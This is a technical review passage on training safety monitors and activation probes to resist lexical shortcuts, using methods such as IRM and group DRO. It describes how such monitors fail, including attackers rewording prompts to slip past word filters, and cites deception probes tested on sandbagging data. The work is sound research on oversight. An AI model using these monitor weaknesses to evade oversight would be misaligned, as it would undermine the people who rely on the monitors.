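Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a classifier to ignore a property of a text. Let X be the text, Y the label and Z the property, such as the presence of alarming vocabulary. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

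f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For a monitor, this means a prompt would get the same score if its writer had expressed the same intent in different words. Developers rarely have that other version of the prompt, so Veitch and colleagues derive two conditions that developers can check on ordinary data.

- **Marginal independence:** f(X) is independent of Z. The distribution of scores is the same for prompts with the word as for prompts without it.
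- **Conditional independence:** f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Harmless prompts have the same distribution of scores with the word as without it, and so do harmful prompts.

Which condition an invariant classifier must meet depends on how the data arose. Sometimes the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. The marginal condition then applies if sentiment and helpfulness are correlated through a common cause. For example, book reviewers might be more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers might also vote "helpful" more readily. The conditional condition applies when the label causes the text, as when a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. It also applies when the text causes the label but the correlation comes only from how someone selected the examples, provided the property carries no real information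 about the label.

Among the 1,000 prompts used earlier to illustrate ordinary training, a perfect monitor would flag 90% of the 500 with the alarming word and 10% of the 500 without it, which violates marginal independence. A monitor that satisfies marginal independence has to flag the same share of both sets, so it can be at most 60% accurate on this data. Conditional independence allows the perfect monitor, because that monitor flags every harmful prompt and no harmless one, with or without the word.

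Veitch and colleagues tested each condition by adding a penalty to the training loss when a classifier violated it. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the alteration correlated with the star rating. The rating causes the text in this setup, so the conditional penalty should work better. When the researchers reversed the alteration, the conditional penalty reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty's best result was 2.8%, and it made the classifier less accurate. In an experiment with natural reviews, where the product's category caused the text, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment words. On MultiNLI, where crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and the marginal penalty did not.

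### Which condition fits a label of harmful intent?

Conditional independence is usually the better choice, although the argument for it is not conclusive. If the label represents the writer's intent, then the label causes the text, because the intent exists before the prompt and shapes its wording. But most datasets record an annotator's judgment, made after reading the prompt. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies data annotated afterwards as cases where the text causes the label. The writer's intent and the annotator's judgment can also differ. *GLiGuard* describes benchmark prompts that ask about lethal methods or describe a planned theft but are labeled "safe".

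A dataset may also combine both directions, for instance if it pairs harmful prompts that workers wrote on request with ordinary prompts that annotators later judged harmless. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording the direction for each example so that developers can treat the parts differently. But even for annotated prompts, the annotator's judgment is usually a proxy for the writer's intent, and enforcing marginal independence would penalize a monitor for identifying that intent correctly.

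The theory of Veitch and colleagues fits some alarming words better than others. In their model of cases where the label causes the text, the property Z may be correlated with the label but isn't caused by it. This is true of vocabulary that comes from a writer's profession or style, but not of the word "bomb" in a request from someone who wants to build one, because the intent is the reason the word is there.

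Satisfying conditional independence also doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose an alarming word raises the scores of biologists' harmless prompts and lowers those of gamers' harmless prompts. The two effects could cancel, leaving the overall distribution of scores unchanged even though the word affects every score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows mathematically that invariant classifiers must satisfy certain independence conditions, but that satisfying them gives little assurance about how invariant a classifier is.

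### What a monitor gains and loses by using words

The best argument for keeping words is that they can narrow a search with little compute. In the example above, a word filter would send only about 0.6% of general users' prompts to a stronger classifier, and those prompts would include 60% of the harmful ones. An operator can also read the word list and see exactly why the filter flagged a prompt.

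Such rules can be accurate where wording is predictable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used one to detect refusals by searching the first 600 characters of a model's response for set phrases. The rule agreed with a panel of three language models on 97.3% of a sample of 150, with no false alarms and four missed refusals. Harmful requests are harder to detect this way than refusals, because people disguise them.

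Sometimes a name is the main evidence that a request is dangerous. RefusalBench contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that pose the same task for different targets, from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins of dangerous pathogens. A monitor that ignored those names would have almost no other way to tell the prompts apart. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the model that separated them best, refusing the most dangerous kind 79 percentage points more often than the harmless kind.

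The argument against using words is strongest when they alone decide the outcome. The filter misses 40% of harmful prompts from the start. If attackers cut their use of the word from 60% of harmful prompts to 6%, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the filter misses 94%. It also sends 30% of biologists' harmless prompts for review. Harmless uses of alarming words vary widely. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates training prompts for 18 types, including homonyms, definitions, satire, political metaphors and professional contexts. A classifier can also block a harmless request that contains no figurative language. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), one blocked a request for a plan to study synthetic biology.

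Ignoring words can also make a monitor less accurate. Veitch and colleagues note that an invariant classifier gives up any information the property affects, even information that is useful everywhere, and researchers have measured a loss of accuracy in toxicity detection. On the same 1,000 prompts, a monitor that relies on the word is 90% accurate overall but wrong about every harmless prompt that contains it, whereas a monitor that uses only the 85% accurate signal of intent is 85% accurate in every group. Giving up five points of average accuracy seems worthwhile for a monitor that makes the final decision, but not for a first filter whose false alarms do little harm.

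A reasonable target is for the monitor that makes the decision to keep its score unchanged when the vocabulary changes but the writer's intent and request stay the same. "How can I kill a Python process?" should score the same as "How can I stop a Python process?", and "How can I kill a person?" the same as "How can I end someone's life?" Replacing a human protein with a toxin changes the request itself, so the score may change. To meet this target, a monitor can still use words but must take account of their context. The monitor in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, for example, flags few of XSTest's safe prompts despite their alarming words.

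A monitor that gave every prompt the same score would meet this target but be useless. Veitch and colleagues produced such a classifier on MultiNLI by making the penalty too strong. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that changes the correct label. A sensitivity test might change "a Python process" to "a person", which should raise the score.

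## Does invariant risk minimization remove the shortcut?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) removes a shortcut completely in small artificial tasks, but it has only weakened one in real text. It is attractive because developers don't have to list the shortcut words and need only data sorted into environments.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with photographs of cows. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is not part of what defines a cow. Ordinary training pools the photographs and loses this clue. IRM treats each country as a separate environment and looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

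Formally, IRM solves

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every e

Here e is a training environment and Rᵉ is the average loss on its examples. Φ turns an input into features and w turns those features into a score, so w∘Φ is the whole monitor. The sum is the ordinary training objective. The constraint requires that no other classifier w̄ achieve a lower loss than w on the same features in any environment. The problem is "bilevel" because checking the constraint requires a separate minimization in each environment.

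That is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They call the result IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ]

Φ now produces the score, and w is a "dummy" classifier, a single number fixed at 1.0 that multiplies the score. It is unrelated to a probe's weight vector. ∇ is the derivative of the environment's loss with respect to w, measured at w = 1.0. When the derivative is zero, making every score slightly larger or smaller by the same factor would not reduce the loss. The objective adds the square of this derivative, multiplied by λ. λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy, and with λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

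To see why this should work, suppose half the prompts in each of two environments are harmful. An alarming word agrees with the label (present in a harmful prompt or absent from a harmless one) 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A signal of intent agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. The best log-odds weight for the word is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. The best weight for intent is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. A classifier trained on the word alone, using pooled data from the two environments, learns a weight in between, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

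| | 80% environment | 90% environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for the word | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Best weight for intent | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss using only the word, weight 1.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Loss using only intent, weight 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Derivative using only the word | +0.087 | −0.087 |
| Derivative using only intent | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favors the word classifier, because its losses total 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the intent classifier. Invariant risk minimization adds a penalty based on the squared derivatives, which is 0.015λ for the word classifier and zero for the intent classifier. The intent classifier therefore has a lower total than this word classifier once λ exceeds about 19.

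Arjovsky and colleagues used the same percentages in an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with color in place of the word. In the test images, color agreed with the label only 10% of the time. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) reports test accuracy of 17% for ordinary training and 66.9% for IRM, where a perfect reader of digits would score 75%. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the comparison gave IRM an advantage, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, including λ, by looking at performance on the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ without looking at test performance.

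### From a toy task to real sentences

Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on natural language inference in three increasingly realistic settings. In the toy setting, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. They made a quarter of the training labels wrong, then appended an extra letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the extra letter always indicated the wrong label. A classifier trained the ordinary way scored 85% on the training data and 0% on the test data. One trained with IRM scored 75% and 100%, exactly as the theory predicts for a classifier that ignores the extra letter.

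For the next setting, they inserted one of three made-up tokens at the start of each hypothesis in SNLI and trained BERT, a small pretrained language model. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also trained a reference model on the same sentences without the tokens.

| Token agrees with the label in the test | Ordinary training | IRM | Never saw the token in training |
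|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% (no information) | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Never | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

When the token was always misleading, IRM recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ordinary training had lost, or somewhat less than half. The potential loss from ordinary training was also smaller than in the toy task. The sentences allow about 90% accuracy and the token only 80%, so the model could improve its training accuracy by learning the real task as well.

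The last setting used the shortcuts already present in SNLI and MultiNLI. Dranker and colleagues could not insert these shortcuts at will, so they trained a deliberately biased model, such as one that saw only the hypothesis, and sorted examples by whether that model was confidently right ("aligned"), confidently wrong ("misaligned") or unsure ("unbiased"). They then mixed aligned and misaligned examples in different proportions to create environments where the shortcut's strength differed. On SNLI, IRM raised accuracy on misaligned examples from 62.6% to 65.1%, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on aligned examples and from 84.5% to 82.6% on unbiased ones. The 2.5-point gain is about the size of the variation between IRM runs with different random seeds (a standard deviation of 2.3 points). Some misaligned examples may simply be hard, since human annotators also disagreed about them more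 often.

For word overlap on MultiNLI, IRM gained 1.5 points on misaligned examples, with a standard deviation of 3.9. It did better on entailments whose sentences share few words but slightly worse on non-entailments whose sentences share many. A monitor with the same pattern would catch more harmful prompts that lack alarming words but flag more harmless prompts that contain them. IRM also did worse than ordinary training on HANS, which tests those high-overlap non-entailments, and no better on a separate test for hypothesis clues. The shortcut was weaker when measured with the biased model, but the improvement didn't extend to tests built by other researchers.

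Three properties of the training data affected the results:

- **Prevalence** is the share of examples that contain any biased feature, whether it points to the right label or the wrong one. IRM improved as prevalence rose, perhaps because more examples then contribute to the penalty.
- **Strength** is how often the biased feature points to the right label. As it rose, ordinary training deteriorated faster than IRM, so IRM's advantage grew.
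- **Size** mattered most for the natural shortcuts. Ordinary training won on small datasets, and for word overlap IRM won only on the largest, about 245,000 examples.

In the experiments with less data, some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy. A developer can at least recognize these runs because they perform just as badly on the training data.

Training sets for monitors often have too few prompts, and the shortcut is often too rare in them. Any one alarming word appears in only a small share of prompts, although alarming vocabulary as a whole may appear in many. Wang and colleagues trained each of their probes on at most 1,000 prompts. However, a linear probe has far fewer weights to learn than BERT, so it may need less data than these experiments suggest.

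### Toxicity classifiers

Adragna and colleagues ran the test closest to a safety probe, since they trained a linear classifier on frozen features. They used a pretrained sentence encoder to convert online news comments from the Civil Comments dataset into fixed lists of numbers, then trained logistic regression on those lists to recognize toxic comments. The shortcut was whether a comment concerned a particular group, such as Muslims. It agreed with the toxicity label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

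| Comments about | Training environments: ordinary | Training environments: IRM | Test: ordinary | Test: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved test accuracy by 5 to 10 points in three of the four cases, but the researchers estimated that a classifier free of the shortcut could reach about 80%. To check where the gain came from, they added a marker of the group to each comment's features. For comments about Black people, test accuracy then fell a further 9.4 points with ordinary training but only 2.1 with IRM, which is good evidence that IRM relied less on the group. IRM also reduced the average gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments from 49.6 to 29.8 points,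 though a classifier that satisfied conditional independence would have no gap.

IRM probably relied on comment length instead. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler encodings, one that added up the vectors of a comment's words and one that averaged them. Both point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the number of words. IRM scored 62.3% in the test with the sum, but only 50% with the average, which is no better than guessing. Length happened to predict toxicity equally well in both training environments, so the penalty didn't discourage IRM from using it. Length would be a poor guide on a platform that limits how long posts can be. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers tuned both methods partly on the test environment.

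Larger comparisons on Civil Comments show little benefit from IRM. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for changes between training and test data, tried several values of λ for IRM and selected the smallest, 1.0. In the example with the 80% and 90% environments, a model trained with a penalty that small would still use the word.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) also tested V-REx, a close variant of IRM. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives the V-REx penalty as λ·Varₑ(Rᵉ), the variance of the loss across environments. In the same example, V-REx would penalize relying on the word, which gives losses of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two environments, but not relying on intent, which gives a loss of 0.56 in both. It would also penalize a good monitor if intent were harder to recognize in one environment than in another. On Civil Comments, ordinary training remained competitive with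 both IRM and V-REx, even after the researchers added errors to the labels.

### Why a shortcut can pass the test

Comment length passed because two environments were too few to rule it out. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many are enough. They model each input as a mix of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. If everything is linear and there are E training environments, the best solution to the full IRM problem uses only invariant features when E > d_e, but also relies on environmental features when E ≤ d_e and the environments differ in the usual way.

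This is because shortcuts can be combined. Suppose "kill" is a stronger clue to harm in prompts from a chat service than in prompts from a programmers' forum, and "exploit" is stronger on the forum by the same amount. Neither word is invariant, but a score that adds the two can be equally predictive in both places. IRM then does not penalize the score, and using it lowers the loss. Adding a third environment where both words are weak clues would show that the score is not invariant. In general, each environment adds one equation that a combination of shortcuts must satisfy, and d_e shortcuts can be combined to satisfy d_e equations.

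The result is worse for nonlinear monitors. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data, so its penalty is close to zero, but that behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on inputs unlike the training data. If the shortcuts reverse on those inputs, it is almost always wrong. This proves that the objective permits such a classifier, but not that training would find it. The same argument applies to V-REx and several other variants.

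Kamath and colleagues identify a separate flaw in IRMv1, which can fail even when the full IRM objective succeeds. In the earlier example, the word agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time. If the signal of intent is right 95% of the time instead of 75%, full IRM ignores the word. IRMv1 with a very large λ gives intent a weight of 2.94 and the word a weight of 2.04, so the penalty makes the monitor more dependent on the word than ordinary training does, which gives the word a weight of 1.73.

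This can happen because IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would reduce the loss in each environment. In the 90% environment, the classifier is slightly underconfident when the word and intent agree and overconfident when they conflict. In the 80% environment, these errors are reversed. The errors cancel within each environment, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that number is zero. Intent still outweighs the word, but a harmful prompt without the word gets a 71% probability of harm, compared with 77% under ordinary training. A monitor with a threshold of 75% would therefore miss it. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help.

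With the loss used here, the flaw appears when the signal of intent is more than about 92% accurate. A probe could realistically reach that range, since language models exceeded that accuracy when Wang and colleagues asked them to judge harm. So IRMv1 may be least reliable where the activations carry the best information about intent.

Sampling noise causes a different failure. With three environments, Kamath and colleagues shifted the percentages by half a point or less, as happens in finite samples. No useful classifier then satisfied the constraint exactly, and with a very large λ the solution gave every input the same score. Dranker and colleagues' collapsed runs ended in the same kind of solution.

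### What a probe would need

No published study appears to have tested IRM or V-REx on an activation probe for safety, so the case for using them on probes rests on the theory and the toxicity experiment. Adding the penalty to a linear probe would be easy and take little compute, since the monitored model's weights stay fixed. Finding enough suitable environments is harder.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved, for a linear setting, that invariance across the training environments extends to all others if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. The smallest of Tsatsos's probes had 3,584 inputs, and a linear probe produces a single number, so r = 1 and the formula gives 7,167 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were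 often enough in their experiments.

The condition from Rosenfeld and colleagues is easier to meet because only the directions that carry shortcuts count toward it. But Fomin's collection of 18 datasets, which is large for this field, would probably still not meet it. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. If every prompt is malicious, the best classifier flags everything, so a classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can't be optimal on that dataset. Unless a developer merges datasets, that leaves seven usable environments, fewer than the 14 shortcut features Fomin counted on Llama 3.1 8B alone.

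The relationship between the label and the features the monitor is supposed to learn must also be the same in every environment. Two random halves of a dataset are useless because every shortcut is equally strong in both. Shortcuts vary in strength between separate datasets, but the relationship the monitor should learn often varies too. If one dataset counts questions about lethal methods as harmful and another doesn't, IRM treats a legitimate feature as a shortcut. The share of harmful prompts also affects this relationship. Suppose a signal of intent is right 75% of the time for harmful and harmless prompts alike. When it indicates harm, the chance that the prompt is harmful is 75% if half of all prompts are harmful, but only 25% if a tenth are. A developer would therefore need to balance the labels in each dataset before applying the penalty.

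The requirement would be easier to meet with fewer inputs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reduced the inputs without IRM. They trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other datasets. Some probes used only a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging. Using labeled test examples to choose about 15 components raised AUROC to 0.93 and 0.83, with the probe's weights still fitted only on the role-playing data.

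A language model chose 19 of the components from their descriptions, without seeing the test data, and this selection scored 0.88 and 0.66. If at least one of a probe's 19 inputs reflects real deception, the probe can have at most 18 shortcut directions, so 19 suitable environments would be enough under Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model. Most developers still have fewer environments than that, and the small gain on sandbagging suggests that the selection can discard useful information.

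Developers can also construct the environments themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) deliberately varies the strength of the shortcuts in its text-classification training sets, because IRM depends on that variation. For a monitor, this might mean changing how often "kill" appears in harmless prompts from one environment to the next. But a developer who can do that already knows which word is the shortcut, and so gives up IRM's main advantage. That developer could instead sort the prompts into groups and train directly on the group with the highest loss.

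## Does training on the worst-performing group help?

Training on the worst-performing group can greatly improve a classifier's accuracy on examples where a shortcut would give the wrong answer, but balancing the groups often works about as well. Both approaches need examples in every group, and both target only the shortcuts the developer used to define the groups.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

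min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

θ is the monitor's weights, and L_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. A group's size doesn't matter, so the two small rows of the 1,000-prompt example count as much as the two large ones.

### How the algorithm works

Switching abruptly to whichever group is worst at each step makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give every group a weight q_g and adjust the weights gradually. Each update has two steps:

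1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Move θ a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted loss, Σ q_g·L_g.

This example uses the version of the 1,000 prompts with a signal of intent that is right 85% of the time, where ordinary training gives the word more weight than intent. The table shows two updates that start from the log-odds weights of ordinary training, with η = 0.5 and a step size of 1 for θ.

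| | q, each large row | q, each small row | Word's weight | Intent's weight | Loss, large rows | Loss, small rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 1.40 |
| After one update | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| After two updates | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.41 | 2.13 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Best solution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first update, the large rows' weights grow by a factor of exp(0.5 × 0.09) = 1.05 and the small rows' by exp(0.5 × 1.40) = 2.01. After rescaling, the small rows hold two-thirds of the total weight, though they contain only a tenth of the prompts. The step in θ then gives intent more weight than the word. Accuracy in the small rows rises from 0% to 85%, while overall accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Later updates keep reducing the word's weight. If that weight drops below zero, the large rows become the worst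 groups and their q starts to grow again.

At the best solution all four groups have equal weight, so balancing the groups from the start would have produced the same monitor. Sagawa and colleagues prove more generally that when the loss is convex, as the usual loss for a linear probe is, some fixed weighting of the groups leads to the group DRO solution. The right weights are not always equal, and finding them is as hard as running group DRO. For a neural network whose layers are all trained, such a weighting may not exist.

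### Why the monitor must not fit its training data perfectly

A monitor that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the factor exp(η·L_g) is close to 1 for all of them. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI until it fitted the data, group DRO reached 99.0% accuracy in the worst group on the training set but only 66.4% on the test set, barely above ordinary training's 65.7%. When they stopped training early, worst-group test accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, and group DRO's average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than ordinary training's. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on image classifiers but did not help BERT.

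The same problem occurs when training starts from a finished classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to already-trained classifiers, whose losses were often so small that the weights barely changed.

An activation probe can easily fit its training data perfectly. With 4,096 inputs and 400 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always classify every prompt correctly, even if the labels are random. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyze what such a probe learns. As training continues, its weights approach the direction of the "max-margin" solution:

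min over w of ‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here yᵢ is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and the activations are centered so that the constant b drops out. The solution favors directions in which the activations vary widely, because a small weight can separate examples along them. If an alarming word produces such a direction, the probe can classify most prompts along it and fit the exceptions using accidental details of their activations. It then gets every training prompt right but fails on new exceptions, which have different details.

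The max-margin problem contains no group weights, so giving the small groups more weight doesn't change the solution the probe approaches. Deleting examples from the large groups does change it, because each deletion removes a constraint. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in a simulation with one shortcut, one genuine signal and 1,200 noise inputs. Cutting the large groups to the size of the small ones led the classifier to use the genuine signal. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

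A developer who wants to use group DRO on a probe should therefore stop early or penalize large weights, and choose the stopping point or penalty strength by worst-group accuracy on held-out prompts. Because models overfit small groups more, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is three times as large for a group of 50 prompts as for a group of 450. On a dataset of bird photographs, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

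Holstege and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. Before fitting the probe, they "whiten" the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. This raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on the bird photographs, where the shortcut is the background, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation. They suggest that negation words may not produce a dominant direction and that the task itself may require them. Both could also be true of alarming words.

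### Results on text from 2019 to 2021

The standard results on text come from fine-tuning BERT. Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with simpler methods on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words, and Civil Comments, where it is mentions of demographic groups. They balanced the groups either by subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, or by resampling, which draws equally often from each group. The table shows accuracy in the worst-performing group.

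| Method | Uses group labels in training | MultiNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Balancing the labels only, by resampling | No | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balancing the groups, by subsampling | Yes | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Balancing the groups, by resampling | Yes | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% | 69.9% |

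Group DRO is clearly best on MultiNLI, but balancing does at least as well on Civil Comments. Balancing the labels alone accounts for more than half of the gain there, since only 11% of the comments are toxic. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 minutes for group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is an exception because the negation words help with only a small share of its examples. By their count, about 7% of the training examples contain one. Subsampling to the size of the smallest group leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples and discards most of what the classifier could learn about the task. Resampling keeps every example but repeats the smallest group many times, which Sagawa and colleagues found overemphasized that group at the expense of others. Group DRO avoids this problem because a group's weight shrinks once its loss is lower than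 the others'. Monitors may resemble MultiNLI more than Civil Comments, since any one alarming word appears in few prompts.

### When nobody has labeled the groups

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to guess which examples belong to the small groups. The developer briefly trains a classifier the ordinary way, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a new classifier on data that repeats those examples several times. In the 1,000-prompt example, the first monitor relies on the word, so it misclassifies exactly the 100 prompts in the small groups. Including each of them nine times would balance the four groups.

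On MultiNLI, the first-round errors included 67% of the worst group's examples, but these made up only 2.2% of all the errors. The rest included examples from every other group. A monitor's errors would also include prompts with debatable labels, and repeating those would teach it the annotators' mistakes. A probe that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors to repeat, so the developer would have to stop the first round early.

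Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on Civil Comments. These gains are larger than those Idrissi and colleagues report. The difference on MultiNLI is hard to explain, because both teams used BERT and tuned their settings for the worst group. On Civil Comments, Idrissi and colleagues had less to gain because ordinary training gave them a much better result than it gave Liu and colleagues.

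Developers still need group labels to choose settings for Just Train Twice. On the bird photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group and 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. A small labeled set can be enough, since worst-group accuracy stayed at about 87% with only 119 labeled validation images. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they tested, including group DRO, also depended on group labels for tuning, and concluded that the labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

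### Retraining only the last layer

A network trained the ordinary way may already have learned the features it needs but combine them badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) builds on this idea with Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new final layer on a small dataset with balanced groups. Holstege and colleagues describe last-layer methods as remarkably effective, citing *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) as part of the evidence.

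The final layer is a linear classifier on fixed activations, so retraining it on balanced data is the same procedure as fitting an activation probe on that data. The main difference is that Deep Feature Reweighting usually starts from a network trained on the task itself, whereas a monitored language model was trained to predict and write text. A few hundred balanced prompts could be enough to find a usable signal of intent in the model's activations, but balancing can't create a signal that isn't there. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, come close to this setup but still raised many false alarms on OR-Bench.

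Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining on medical data can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. In the 2026 reproducibility study, group DRO generally made stronger corrections than last-layer retraining, probably because it could change the whole network. However, it often needed hundreds of passes through the data, while last-layer retraining needed only a few. A probe cannot benefit from changing the whole network, because the monitored model's weights stay fixed.

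Fixed weights also mean the shortcut stays in the activations, even if the probe ignores it. A second probe trained on unbalanced data could still learn to use it. Retraining a whole text-based monitor is not guaranteed to remove the shortcut either. *BiasFlow* (2026) cautions that high worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a network's features no longer depend on the shortcut.

### Groups from a word list

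Groups are easier to label for lexical shortcuts than for most others, because a program can search each prompt for a list of words. Sagawa and colleagues labelled the groups in all of MultiNLI by searching for only "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

These methods don't directly address shortcuts based on words missing from the list. Suppose the list contains "kill" but not "poison", and 10 of the 450 harmless prompts without "kill" mention poison. A monitor that flags all 10 is still 97.8% accurate in that group, so neither group DRO nor balancing would target these errors. Giving each word its own groups quickly becomes impractical, because 10 words, each present or absent, combined with two labels make 2,048 groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection to group methods in general, and adds that a handful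 of examples can't represent the variety within a group.

The usual compromise is to merge the words into a single yes-or-no property, as Liu and colleagues did with eight demographic categories in Civil Comments. A failure on one of the words can then go unnoticed in the merged group. An algorithm can also find the groups. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) do this in *Robust Debias* to reduce social stereotypes in models such as BERT, arguing that nobody can list the words for every kind of bias. However, supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work when the groups are somewhat wrong.

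### Tests on safety monitors

The closest test on a current safety monitor involves dialect rather than single words. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied text filters that screen prompts for image generators. Some of these filters flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts are in a non-standard dialect. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on prompts in Standard American English and five other varieties, and treated each combination of variety and label as a group, for 12 groups in total. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over 10 runs, for different shares of Standard American English in the training data.

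| Share of Standard American English | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 68.2% | not possible | not possible |

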